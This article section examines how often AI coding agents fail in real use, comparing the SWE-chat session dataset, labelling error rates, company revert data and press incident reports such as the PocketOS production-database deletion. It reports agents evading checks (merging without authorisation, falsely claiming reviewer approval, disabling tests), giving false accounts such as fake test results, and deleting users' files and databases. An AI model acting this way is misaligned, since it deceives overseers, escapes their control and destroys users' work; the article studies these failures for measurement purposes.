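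When four people compared simulated and real users in *SWE-Together*, they mistook the simulated one for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. An agent may still perform differently with the two. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) notes that simulated users can differ from real ones in how they interact and fail, and that *SWE-Together* keeps the content and order of the recorded messages, which limits how the simulated user can respond when a new agent takes a different path. *UserSWE* (2026) warns that the personality chosen for the simulated user can substantially change an agent's score.

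Researchers are trying to get around these limits in different ways. *SWE-WhatIf* generates new replies from the recorded user's intentions, while *SWE-DIVE* (2026) turns tasks from existing benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, into conversations with several types of user. Giving agents a tool for questioning the user, as *SWE-INTERACT* does, may also change how they behave. In Baumann's real sessions, agents asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

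Even the tests built from real sessions cover a narrow part of ordinary use. Wu and colleagues turned only 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions (about 1%) into tasks. They rejected sessions whose main result depended on a deployment, private credentials or a live service, because a sandbox can't safely reproduce them. The benchmark therefore excludes the conditions in which an agent deleted PocketOS's production database.

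## How often do real sessions go badly?

Recorded sessions include the deployments and live services that benchmarks have to leave out. Much of what researchers know about these sessions comes from SWE-chat, a dataset that Baumann and colleagues released in April 2026 and had more than tripled in size by September. It now holds almost 18,000 sessions. Most of them went reasonably well by the researchers' own rating, but the dataset doesn't provide a failure rate, and the figures that most resemble a failure rate measure something else.

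### How a session enters the dataset

Developers contribute to SWE-chat by installing Entire, an open-source logging tool, and choosing to make their logs public. A session then reaches the researchers in four steps:

1. While the agent works, Entire saves the developer's prompts, the agent's replies and tool calls, and temporary snapshots of the code.
2. When the developer commits code, Entire uses those snapshots to work out which lines the agent wrote and which the developer wrote.
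3. Entire stores the transcript on a separate branch of the repository and links it to the commit.
4. The researchers search GitHub for public repositories with such branches and download the transcripts.

Because each session is linked to a commit, researchers can compare what the agent produced with what the developer kept. But the dataset excludes sessions where the developer abandoned the agent's work and committed nothing.

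### What the main measures count

| Measure | September 2026 | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a success rating of 50 or more out of 100 | 87.5% | Sessions |
| Agent-written code that reaches the commit | 59.4% | Lines the agent wrote |
| Pushback from the user | about 46% | Prompts in Claude Code sessions |
| Requests for clarification from the agent | about 3% | Turns in Claude Code sessions |

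The 12.5% in the first row is not a failure rate. The ratings come from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose instructions allow a score of 50 to 69 when a significant part of the task is incomplete or the solution has a known defect. The agent has met the developer's main goal only if the score is 70 or more. The model read the conversation, a summary of the tool calls and any commit information, but did not run the code.

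A low score doesn't always mean the agent failed, either. When Baumann and colleagues read the 50 lowest-rated sessions in the April release, they often found that the user had ended the session before the agent could deliver anything. In others, the agent had done work unrelated to the request. In one clearer failure, which scored 10, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's corrections.

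The scores are also rough. Two people independently rated 90 sessions, and their agreement was 0.50 on a scale where 1 means identical scores. They agreed more on how the sessions ranked, with a rank correlation of 0.76. The ratings are therefore more useful for comparing groups of sessions than for deciding whether a particular session should score above or below 50.

To calculate how much code reaches the commit, the researchers replay the agent's edits in order and trace each line. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines, then replaces 20 of them with 20 new ones. The developer deletes 30 lines and commits the other 70, which is 58% of the 120 lines the agent wrote. The other 42% is not a failure rate, because it may include rough drafts that the agent replaced and code that the developer needed only for debugging.

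Some deleted code could also survive in another form, for example if the developer rewrites it in a different file. This seems uncommon, since the researchers audited 100 deletions and found nothing similar in the commit for 92 of them. A larger limitation is that they could match sessions to committed lines unambiguously in only 47.7% of cases.

Committed code can still be faulty. In the April release, Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known security weaknesses, before and after each commit. Commits from "vibe coding" sessions, in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, added 0.76 warnings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.08 when people wrote all of it. The vibe-coded commits also removed more warnings, so the net increase was 0.24 per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.04 for the human-written commits. Yet developers kept a larger share of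 the agent's code in vibe coding (59.0%) than when they wrote part of the code themselves (38.2%). The researchers acknowledge that the agent's code could have been better in vibe coding, or developers could have checked it less carefully.

Pushback includes some messages that don't concern a mistake by the agent. The model that labels prompts has instructions to count a change of direction, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", as a correction. A developer who changes her mind therefore adds to the 46% even if the agent did exactly what she asked. The rate also varies with the type of work, reaching 74% for prompts about the visible parts of websites and applications, where a developer can look at each result and immediately ask for an adjustment.

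The pushback rate also depends on whether interruptions count as pushback. For the April release, Baumann and colleagues reported pushback in 44% of turns, including cases where the user stopped the agent mid-task. Without those cases, the rate was 39%.

An agent's clarifying questions are even weaker evidence of failure, since a question can prevent a mistake or waste the developer's time. In SWE-chat, agents asked questions in 6.8% of turns when told to write or change code, and in 2.7% when told to explain or test it.

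### From 46 objections to 5 breakdowns

Tang and colleagues found only about 5 misalignment episodes per 100 user messages on the command line (0.051 per message). Two other counts help explain how the same kind of session can produce figures as different as 46 and 5.

| What the researchers counted | Per 100 user messages |
|---|---|
| Any pushback (Baumann and colleagues) | about 46 |
| Messages that express dissatisfaction (Yang and colleagues) | about 18 |
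| Candidate breakdowns before the evidence check (Tang and colleagues) | about 10 |
| Breakdowns that passed the check (Tang and colleagues) | about 5 |

The figure of 18 comes from a random sample of SWE-chat messages that Yang and colleagues used for comparison. Even if every dissatisfied message in that sample was pushback, about 60% of pushback would contain no dissatisfaction. In much of that 60%, users are probably guiding the agent calmly, such as by adding a detail they left out of the first request. The comparison is approximate because the teams labeled different samples with different models.

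The third figure follows from Tang and colleagues' published results. Their evidence check kept 53.4% of command-line candidates, so the rate before the check must have been nearly twice as high. The check explains a factor of about two in the ninefold gap, and most of the rest comes from their narrower definition.

On these averages, a developer who sends 20 messages in a session will push back about nine times and have one breakdown as Tang and colleagues define it. Only the breakdown is close to what most people mean by a failure.

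### The same dataset five months later

Between the April and September releases, the share of agent-written code that ended up in commits rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. The number of repositories also grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 68.8%. Agents may have improved, but the developers, projects and tools in the sample also changed.

Vibe coding also became more common, rising from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in recent months. Developers keep more of the agent's code in these sessions, so the shift would have raised the overall share of code kept even if agents had not changed. But it can't explain the whole increase, because at April's rates even a complete switch to vibe coding would have brought the share only to 59.0%.

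The share of sessions with a success rating of 50 or more fell slightly, from about 90% in April to 87.5% in September. The code measure improved over the same period, so the two measures could support opposite conclusions about whether agents were getting better. To separate changes in the agents from changes in who was using them, researchers would need to follow the same developers on similar work through both periods.

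A few heavy users also have a large influence on the results. The sessions come from 589 users, an average of about 30 each, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. One group of prompts, about debugging the records that version-control tools keep, has a pushback rate of 74%. Since 61% of those prompts come from Entire's repository, the rate may mostly reflect how one team works on one product rather than a general weakness of agents.

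Sessions by the same developer tend to resemble each other, so the dataset's almost 18,000 sessions give less precise estimates than the same number from 18,000 different people would. Adding more sessions from the same users would not fix this or make up for the lack of private company code.

### Sessions that never reach the dataset

Baumann and colleagues tested how much abandoned sessions could matter. The average success rating in the September release is 73.2. If a further group of sessions made up 20% of the true total, and every one of them deserved a zero, the average would be 0.8 × 73.2, or 58.6. The same calculation works for other shares and for the percentage of sessions rated 50 or more:

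| Abandoned share of all sessions | Average rating | Rated 50 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.2 | 87.5% |
| 10% | 65.9 | 78.8% |
| 20% | 58.6 | 70.0% |
| 30% | 51.2 | 61.3% |

The 20% is an assumption, since nobody knows how many sessions are missing. Scoring them all zero is harsh, because a developer might get a good answer to a question and have no reason to commit anything, or might try out an idea and decide against it. The 58.6 is therefore the worst case if 20% of sessions are missing. If the true share is much higher, the average could be lower.

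Because of this problem, the dataset probably covers total failures less well than irritating mistakes. A session in which the agent wastes an afternoon and produces nothing worth keeping is more likely to be missing from the data than one in which it makes an irritating mistake but still produces a usable result.

### One dataset behind several studies

Several studies that seem to confirm each other use some of the same sessions. Tang and colleagues took 5,785 sessions, more than two-thirds of their command-line data, from an early release of SWE-chat. Yang and colleagues used both SWE-chat and Tang and colleagues' labels. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Salle and colleagues' study of compaction, and the *SWE-Together* benchmark also use SWE-chat sessions.

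These studies could all overstate how much friction ordinary users meet, since the developers in SWE-chat may be unusually demanding, and they could all understate how often agents fail completely, since the worst sessions may be missing. The studies could agree with each other even if they shared these biases, so their agreement doesn't rule them out.

The studies provide a partial check on each other's labels. Tang and colleagues relied mostly on an LLM judge and Yang and colleagues on human annotators, and both found many false claims of success, so that finding is unlikely to be a quirk of one judge. These studies can't establish how far it applies to developers outside the dataset.

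The data also come mostly from one company's models. In the release that Tang and colleagues used, Claude models produced 94.9% of the responses for which the model was known, so they chose not to compare models.

### How labelling errors inflate rare failures

Even with a perfect sample of sessions, the measured rate depends on how often the judge is wrong. Suppose that 2% of sessions contain a certain failure, and that a judge labels 95% of sessions correctly, whether or not they contain it. In 1,000 sessions, the results would be:

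| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure present | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| No failure | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All sessions | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 6.8% of sessions, more than three times the true rate. Only 19 of its 68 flags (28%) are correct. Sessions without the failure are so much more common that even a small error rate among them produces more flags than the real cases do.

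Labelling mistakes distort the measured rates of common behaviours less. In SWE-chat, the labels from the model that identifies pushback matched people's on 79% of test prompts when it only had to decide whether a prompt was pushback. If the model is equally accurate on both kinds of prompt, a measured rate of 46% corresponds to a true rate of about 43%, because mistakes in the two directions nearly cancel out. If all its mistakes were false alarms, the true rate would be 25%, and if it only ever missed pushback, the true rate would be 67%. The 46% is therefore good evidence that pushback is common, but not that it happens in nearly half of cases.

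False alarms are a serious concern when a rate is as low as the 1.8% that Transluce found for severe overselling. Transluce also found severe "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens the checks on its work without the user's permission, in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions. For example, agents merged changes into a project's main version without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Some agents reasoned that they should not disable a test and then disabled it anyway.

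A judge that wrongly flagged 2% of ordinary sessions could produce rates like these even if the behaviour never occurred. To reduce this risk, Transluce's researchers tried their rules on 100 random sessions and checked severe flags by hand. They also used a second model to generate arguments that each severe case was innocent, and revised the rules after reviewing the disagreements.

These precautions make false alarms less likely, but a test on 100 sessions is too small to measure such a low error rate. A judge with no false alarms in 100 ordinary sessions could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 3% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). The cases Transluce describes in detail show that severe misconduct occurs in real sessions, but whether it occurs in 1% or 2% of them is much less certain.

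Researchers can correct for false alarms by checking a random sample of the flags, as Tang and colleagues did. To estimate missed cases, they also have to read sessions that the judge did not flag. If a failure occurs in 2% of sessions, they would have to read a great many unflagged sessions to find even a few missed cases.

### What Anthropic sees in its own data

Anthropic can observe far more people than any public dataset contains. One of its analyses covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The sample averages fewer than two sessions per person, so heavy users influence the results much less than in SWE-chat.

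Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often Claude Code users interrupt the agent while it is working. Users with around 10 sessions did so in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. The increase probably reflects less step-by-step approval rather than worse agent performance. Experienced users let Claude Code act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. Users who approve every action can reject a bad one before it starts, so they have less need to interrupt.

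In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases and stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. At least 19% had little to do with failure, because the user already had enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step personally (7%) or had changed the requirements (5%). A Claude model sorted the interruptions into these groups, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying sessions by hand.

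Anthropic's data and SWE-chat conflict on whether Claude Code or its user is more likely to stop the work, although both cover Claude Code in overlapping months. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. In the April release of SWE-chat, Claude Code asked for clarification in only 1.4% of turns, while users interrupted in about 5%. Baumann and colleagues called the low rate of questions surprising. The two populations differ, and the rules for what counts as a question may differ too.

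Anthropic also reports that, among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This suggests real improvement, although a Claude model judged the successes and Anthropic's employees know the product unusually well. The doubling also doesn't show how often Claude Code succeeds on these tasks, since the rate could have risen from 20% to 40% or from 45% to 90%.

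### What happens to the code afterwards

Another approach is to ignore the session and infer failure from whether other people on the project accept a pull request, reject it or ask for changes. Tang and colleagues cite Ehsani and colleagues (2026), who studied failed pull requests by agents on GitHub, as an example.

The denominator here is pull requests, so it again leaves out work that the developer discarded before submitting. A rejected pull request may also contain good code for a feature that the project doesn't want. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that projects merge agents' pull requests faster than people's but accept fewer of them.

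Acceptance is also weak evidence that anybody checked the code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, in open-source projects, most pull requests written by a person with AI help received no explicit review before they were closed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compared how often pull requests from 224 organisations had a formal review by somebody other than the author. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI pull requests than for others. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it.

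He and colleagues provide the most useful comparison with SWE-chat because their data come from private work at a single company. They followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software business from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. Developers first used Cursor and then mostly Claude Code. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, and output per developer had nearly doubled.

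The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed flat, and so did the share that they later reverted, or undid after merging. If AI-authored changes had needed reverting twice as often as other changes, the overall revert rate would have risen by about 90% as AI came to write most changes. The flat revert rate is good evidence against a large increase in faults serious enough to make a team undo a change.

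Reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, while pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times. The average developer dealt with more reverts because there were more changes, although each change was no more likely to be reverted.

Over the same period, the share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and more of the remaining reviews were approvals without comments. Some faults that reviewers used to catch may therefore have gone unnoticed after merging, which would keep the revert rate low even if more faults were merged. Post-merge fixes also stayed flat, which makes a large hidden increase in faults less likely, although fixes also depend on someone finding the fault.

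A company's revert rate can stay flat even if its developers run into all the problems seen in SWE-chat. A developer can correct an agent nine times in a session, throw away 40% of its code and still submit a sound pull request. The company's merge and revert rates would count that as one successful change and would not measure the time she spent on it.

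## What can user reports and incident stories show about frequency?

Company statistics leave out many of the problems that developers complain about online. Many people learn about coding agents' failures from those complaints and the news stories based on them. Both are poor evidence of how often agents fail, because people never publicly report most failures, and the ones they do report are not typical.

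### From a failure to a report

For any one kind of failure, four numbers determine how many reports to expect:

*reports = sessions × failure rate × chance of being noticed × chance of being reported*

The failure rate is the share of sessions in which the failure happens. The last term applies only to failures that somebody has noticed. In this invented example, two tools have the same failure rate:

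| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Sessions with the failure | 10,000 (1%) | 5,000 (1%) |
| Failures that users notice | 5,000 (50%) | 2,000 (40%) |
| Failures that users report | 100 (2%) | 10 (0.5%) |

Tool A could get ten times as many reports as tool B even if both fail at about the same rate. It might have twice as many sessions, and its users might notice slightly more of the failures and be four times as likely to report the ones they notice, perhaps because the tool has a command for filing a bug. To estimate a failure rate from a count of reports, a researcher would need to know the number of sessions, the share of failures that users notice, and the share of noticed failures that they report. For coding agents, the public rarely has any of these numbers.

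### Why bug counts don't rank the tools

In the bug study by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Code has about seven times as many bugs as Gemini CLI. The two tools could still have the same failure rate if Claude Code had seven times as many sessions. The counts also depend on how each company manages its bug tracker:

| | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries in the tracker | 14,804 | 3,883 | 7,988 |
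| Closed entries labelled as bugs | 3,536 | 1,897 | 618 |
| Bugs in the study | 2,343 | 1,192 | 329 |
| Bugs in the study as a share of all entries | 15.8% | 30.7% | 4.1% |

Gemini CLI's tracker has twice as many entries as Codex's but little more than a quarter as many bugs in the study. A team that seldom applies the "bug" label, or leaves reports open, will have few bugs in a study like this however often its tool fails. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that labelling practices vary between the trackers. The full count of entries is no better as a measure of failure, since trackers also contain feature requests and other messages.

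*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected reports in a different way and found a different ratio. Of its 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 97 concerned Claude Code and 32 concerned Gemini, a ratio of about three to one. Most of the reports (205) came from GitHub issue trackers, so a tool whose users report problems elsewhere would look safer than it is.

Dividing each count by the tool's usage would help, but the companies publish usage in different units. *TraceLab* cites more than 20 million users for GitHub Copilot, more than 7 million monthly users for Cursor, and annualised revenue of $1 billion for Claude Code. None of these figures can be converted into a number of sessions.

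### Rare failures in a very large number of sessions

*Agentic Coding in the Wild*, a study by Liu, Qiu and colleagues published by Microsoft, analysed a sample of GitHub Copilot traffic from June 2026, with 13 million sessions from 3.2 million users. Copilot is a different product from the three command-line agents, and the study measured server load rather than failures, but it shows how much people now use coding agents.

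A failure that happened in one session in 100,000 would occur 130 times in that sample. If one in ten of the affected users posted about it, 13 new stories would appear in a month, or one every two or three days. Readers would reasonably think the failure was common, although only about one user in 25,000 would have experienced it.

### Failures that nobody mentions

Many failures never lead to a complaint. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model identified a failure in 62,557 of them. The user openly indicated a problem in 12% of these, for example by complaining or correcting the answer, and gave no such sign in 79%. The other 9% were mixed.

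Users notice some of the failures that are invisible in this sense. In the most common pattern, the user abruptly left the conversation, and some of those users surely knew the answer was bad. Others accepted a wrong answer because the model gave it confidently.

The 79% is probably too high for coding agents. Most of the conversations had only one user message, so users had little chance to object, and in longer conversations the share of failures that were invisible fell to 50%. Software development was also the field most strongly associated with visible failures. Potts and Sudhof suggest that this is because code is easy to check and users in this field are often experts.

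They also gave 2,000 of the old prompts to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were again invisible. But nobody replied to the new answers, so this experiment can't show whether users would have objected.

Coding agents often don't alert the user to damage they cause. In the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that showed how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%, such as made-up recovery steps or fake test results.

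Users also become less attentive as a session goes on. @IT's Japanese article *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」* reports that in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, about 17% refused the dangerous command when it appeared early in the session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. If attention to the agent's finished work declines similarly, long sessions will produce fewer reports per failure than short ones.

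### Dramatic losses produce more reports

A user who loses a whole project will almost certainly notice and may well write about it. A user with a small error in one function may find it months later, fix it and never connect it with the agent. Another invented example shows how this affects the mixture of reports:

| | Subtle coding error | Deleted project |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
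| Failure rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Failures | 10,000 | 100 |
| Failures that users notice | 1,000 (10%) | 100 (100%) |
| Failures that users report | 1 (0.1%) | 20 (20%) |

The coding error is 100 times as common as the deletion, but the deletion has 20 times as many reports.

Damage is hard to reverse far more often in public reports than in session logs. Among public reports of file misuse with known outcomes, 40% involved permanent loss and another 29% took substantial effort to recover from. In Tang and colleagues' session logs, fewer than 1% of damaging episodes were hard to reverse. The two studies define harm differently, the public reports include leaked passwords, and the logs probably miss some of the worst sessions. Even so, the gap is so wide that selective reporting probably accounts for much of it.

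### One event, many stories

The founder's post about the PocketOS deletion received 6.5 million views on X, according to Notebookcheck. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* lists three press articles about the deletion and links to the post. Many readers have probably seen reports of this single deletion several times.

Stories about new incidents also repeat old ones. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude deleted a year of William Baude's lecture notes while checking page numbers, then retells several earlier accidents. These include the PocketOS deletion, but the article doesn't mention that PocketOS recovered its data. Baude also recovered his files, from Dropbox. The article says so just below the headline, which mentions only the deletion and the agent's apology.

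To count incidents from press coverage, a researcher has to trace each story to its original source and merge the duplicates. She also has to check for later corrections, because the first articles often appear before anyone knows whether any lost data can be recovered.

### What the stories leave out

Many stories don't identify the version of the product. Tom's Hardware, for example, could not establish which model Baude was using. Users can also report the wrong model, because a product may switch models during a session. In another case, a developer lost a 700 GB home directory while testing safeguards against deletion. Anthropic's software had automatically switched the session to Opus 4.8 before the deletion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

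Incident stories also tend to omit the permission mode, sandbox settings and reasoning effort, so readers can't tell whether the accident could happen under the default settings or only after the user had turned off the protections.

Original posts can also disappear. The developer's account of losing 48,218 files is no longer on Reddit, so others can't easily ask him for the log or the cleanup script. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* has a second, more cautious headline, in which Claude Code "allegedly" deleted the files.

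Even when an event is well documented, people may disagree about what the user had asked for. There are at least three versions for PocketOS:

- The AI Incident Database describes an agent working on a task in the staging environment.
- Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, writes that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure and not strictly in a test environment.
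- The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) blames the agent for misinterpreting a routine task.

A researcher could classify the same deletion as overreach by the agent, a mistake in the company's setup or a misread request, depending on which version of the story she used. She could settle much of this with the original prompt and the log, but most stories include neither.

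### Why an agent's confession is not a diagnosis

In reply to a question from the founder, Jer Crane, the PocketOS agent claimed it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. According to Jacobs, it also wrote that it had not checked whether the volume was shared between environments, had not read Railway's documentation and had broken its own rules.

The model generated this answer as it does any other text, by producing a likely reply to the conversation the harness sent it, which included the deletion and Crane's question. It could use the text of its earlier steps, but it had no reliable way to inspect the computation that had produced the command.

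Parts of the answer can still be checked. If the log contains no request for Railway's documentation, the agent was right that it had not read it. The agent's claim that it guessed can't be checked this way, because it is about why the agent acted. The model could have written the same sentence even if nothing about staging had influenced its choice.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that even the reasoning a model writes before it acts doesn't always match what produced the action. An explanation the model writes afterwards is weaker evidence, because by then the prompt contains the outcome and the user's complaint. An investigator could test such an explanation by giving the same log to a model that had no part in the incident and asking it to explain the mistake as if it were its own. If the second model wrote much the same explanation,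 the first model's explanation would have added no information beyond the log.

An agent's explanation of why it broke a rule can also suggest the wrong fix. In one case from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, an agent wrote that it gets focused on solving the problem and skips checking the rules. But a model that had lost the rule when its context was compacted could write the same thing once the user quoted the rule back to it. The fix would then be to reload the rule rather than reword it. The study found 38 reports of ignored instructions and 28 of instructions lost from the context, and an agent's apology alone can't show which of the two happened.

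A confession also focuses attention on the agent's conduct, because that is what the user asked about. Crane put more weight on faults in the systems around the model, such as the token's broad permissions and the location of the backups, which can be confirmed without asking the agent.

### What reports do establish

A well-documented report can prove that a failure is possible. In one case from the same study, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". In most terminals, an unquoted ~ stands for the user's home directory, so the command deleted the home directory instead. Anyone can verify that terminals work this way, and agent developers can add the case to their tests without knowing how common it is.

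Reports can also show how several faults combine. The researchers identified the model as a cause in 168 of the 290 reports, the harness in 218 and the user's review of actions in 105, an average of about 1.7 of these causes per report. One Cursor user, for example, switched off deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The harness figure is high partly because it includes cases where safeguards failed to stop a mistake by the model. These figures come from public reports, so they don't show how often each part fails in ordinary use.

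Users sometimes detect a decline before the company confirms it, as they did with Claude Code in August 2025. But complaints also increase as more people use an agent, even if it fails no more often. Complaints are better evidence of a decline when unrelated users report the same specific change, such as stray Thai characters in English answers, starting around the same date. General complaints that an agent has become less intelligent, like those about Codex in October 2025, are harder to interpret.

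### What trouble-free experience can show

A developer who has used an agent for months without losing a file also has evidence about its reliability, but her experience can't rule out a rare failure, so it doesn't show that the danger is exaggerated.

Suppose she has completed 300 sessions without a loss, and that each session has the same independent chance *p* of causing one. The chance of 300 sessions without a loss is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so her record rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 1%. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trouble-free sessions:

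| Sessions without a loss | Highest rate still compatible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 5,600 | 1 in 1,870 |

The last row uses the rate of hard-to-reverse damage from Tang and colleagues' logs. At five sessions per working day, she would need about four and a half years without a loss to rule out a rate that high.

At that rate, if 1,000 developers each completed 300 sessions, about 850 would have no such damage and about 150 would have at least one case. The two groups could post honest accounts online and reach opposite conclusions about the same product.

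The 1% limit is also optimistic. Her sessions probably involve similar projects and the same settings, so they test fewer situations than 300 unrelated sessions would. The product may have changed several times. She can count only the losses she noticed, and if she would notice half of them, her record rules out only rates above about 2%.

### What a useful report contains

Ezell and colleagues recommend that reports of agent incidents include the relevant parts of the activity log, the exact model and system version, and a description of the tools the agent could use. Users can remove private information from the log first. For a command-line coding agent, a report that others can investigate would contain:

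- the user's exact request and any instruction files that applied
- the commands and edits, with their output, times and any compactions
- the version of the harness and the model that was running when the failure happened
- the permission mode, sandbox settings and reasoning effort
- the operating system, the type of terminal, and any links between folders
- the state of the files before and after, and whether the user recovered them

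The user should copy the log before attempting a repair, which may overwrite it. The company may also have its own record for a short time. Ezell and colleagues note that, at the time of their paper, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing.

All of this helps to explain a failure, but estimating its frequency also requires a denominator, such as the number of sessions the user has run with the same setup. Even with that number, people who have just lost data are more likely to write a report than people who haven't. Recruiting users in advance and recording every session would be better, because the uneventful ones would also count. The sessions Baumann and colleagues collect from public repositories include uneventful work, but not every session each user ran.

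### What incident databases add

Incident databases correct some of these problems. The AI Incident Database groups articles about the same event under one number, so a widely shared story counts only once. Its entry for PocketOS also records that Railway helped recover the data. The OECD entry describes "significant data loss" without mentioning the recovery. Its automatic classification also lists real estate among the industries affected, although PocketOS serves car rental businesses.

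Both databases take their incidents from news articles, according to Ezell and colleagues, so they include only events that the press covered. They also lack the logs, system details and tool information that an investigator would need. The OECD defines an incident by its harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or damage to property. An agent's false report about its work is unlikely to qualify if it only wastes an hour of a developer's time, although such reports are far more common than deleted databases.

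Counting incidents also requires deciding which ones involve AI. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents, notes that AI incidents are hard to distinguish from other incidents once agents use ordinary tools. If an agent writes a cleanup script that deletes the wrong files, one database might record this as an AI incident and another as an ordinary software fault.

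The software company Docker also published a list in May 2026, according to @IT. It covers serious incidents over 16 months, including attacks by outsiders as well as accidents, and sorts the risks into six categories. Like the databases, it can help developers decide what to guard against, but it doesn't record how many sessions went well.

### What surveys could add

A survey can reach people who would never write a public report. *TraceLab* reports that 84% of developers in the 2025 Stack Overflow Developer Survey used or planned to use AI tools, but that figure measures adoption, not failure. Asking developers whether AI tools frustrate them wouldn't give a failure rate either, because someone who had one bad session could give the same answer as someone who had fifty.

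A more useful survey would ask a random sample of users how many sessions they had run in the past month and how many had caused a specific kind of damage. It would not need to be very large, because each person can report on many sessions. If 1,000 respondents had each run 100 sessions, the survey would cover 100,000 sessions. At one case of hard-to-reverse damage per 1,870 sessions, that would include about 53 cases, compared with the 11 in Tang and colleagues' logs. The survey would depend on people's memories and miss damage they had not discovered, but it would include private company work and sessions whose logs no longer exist.
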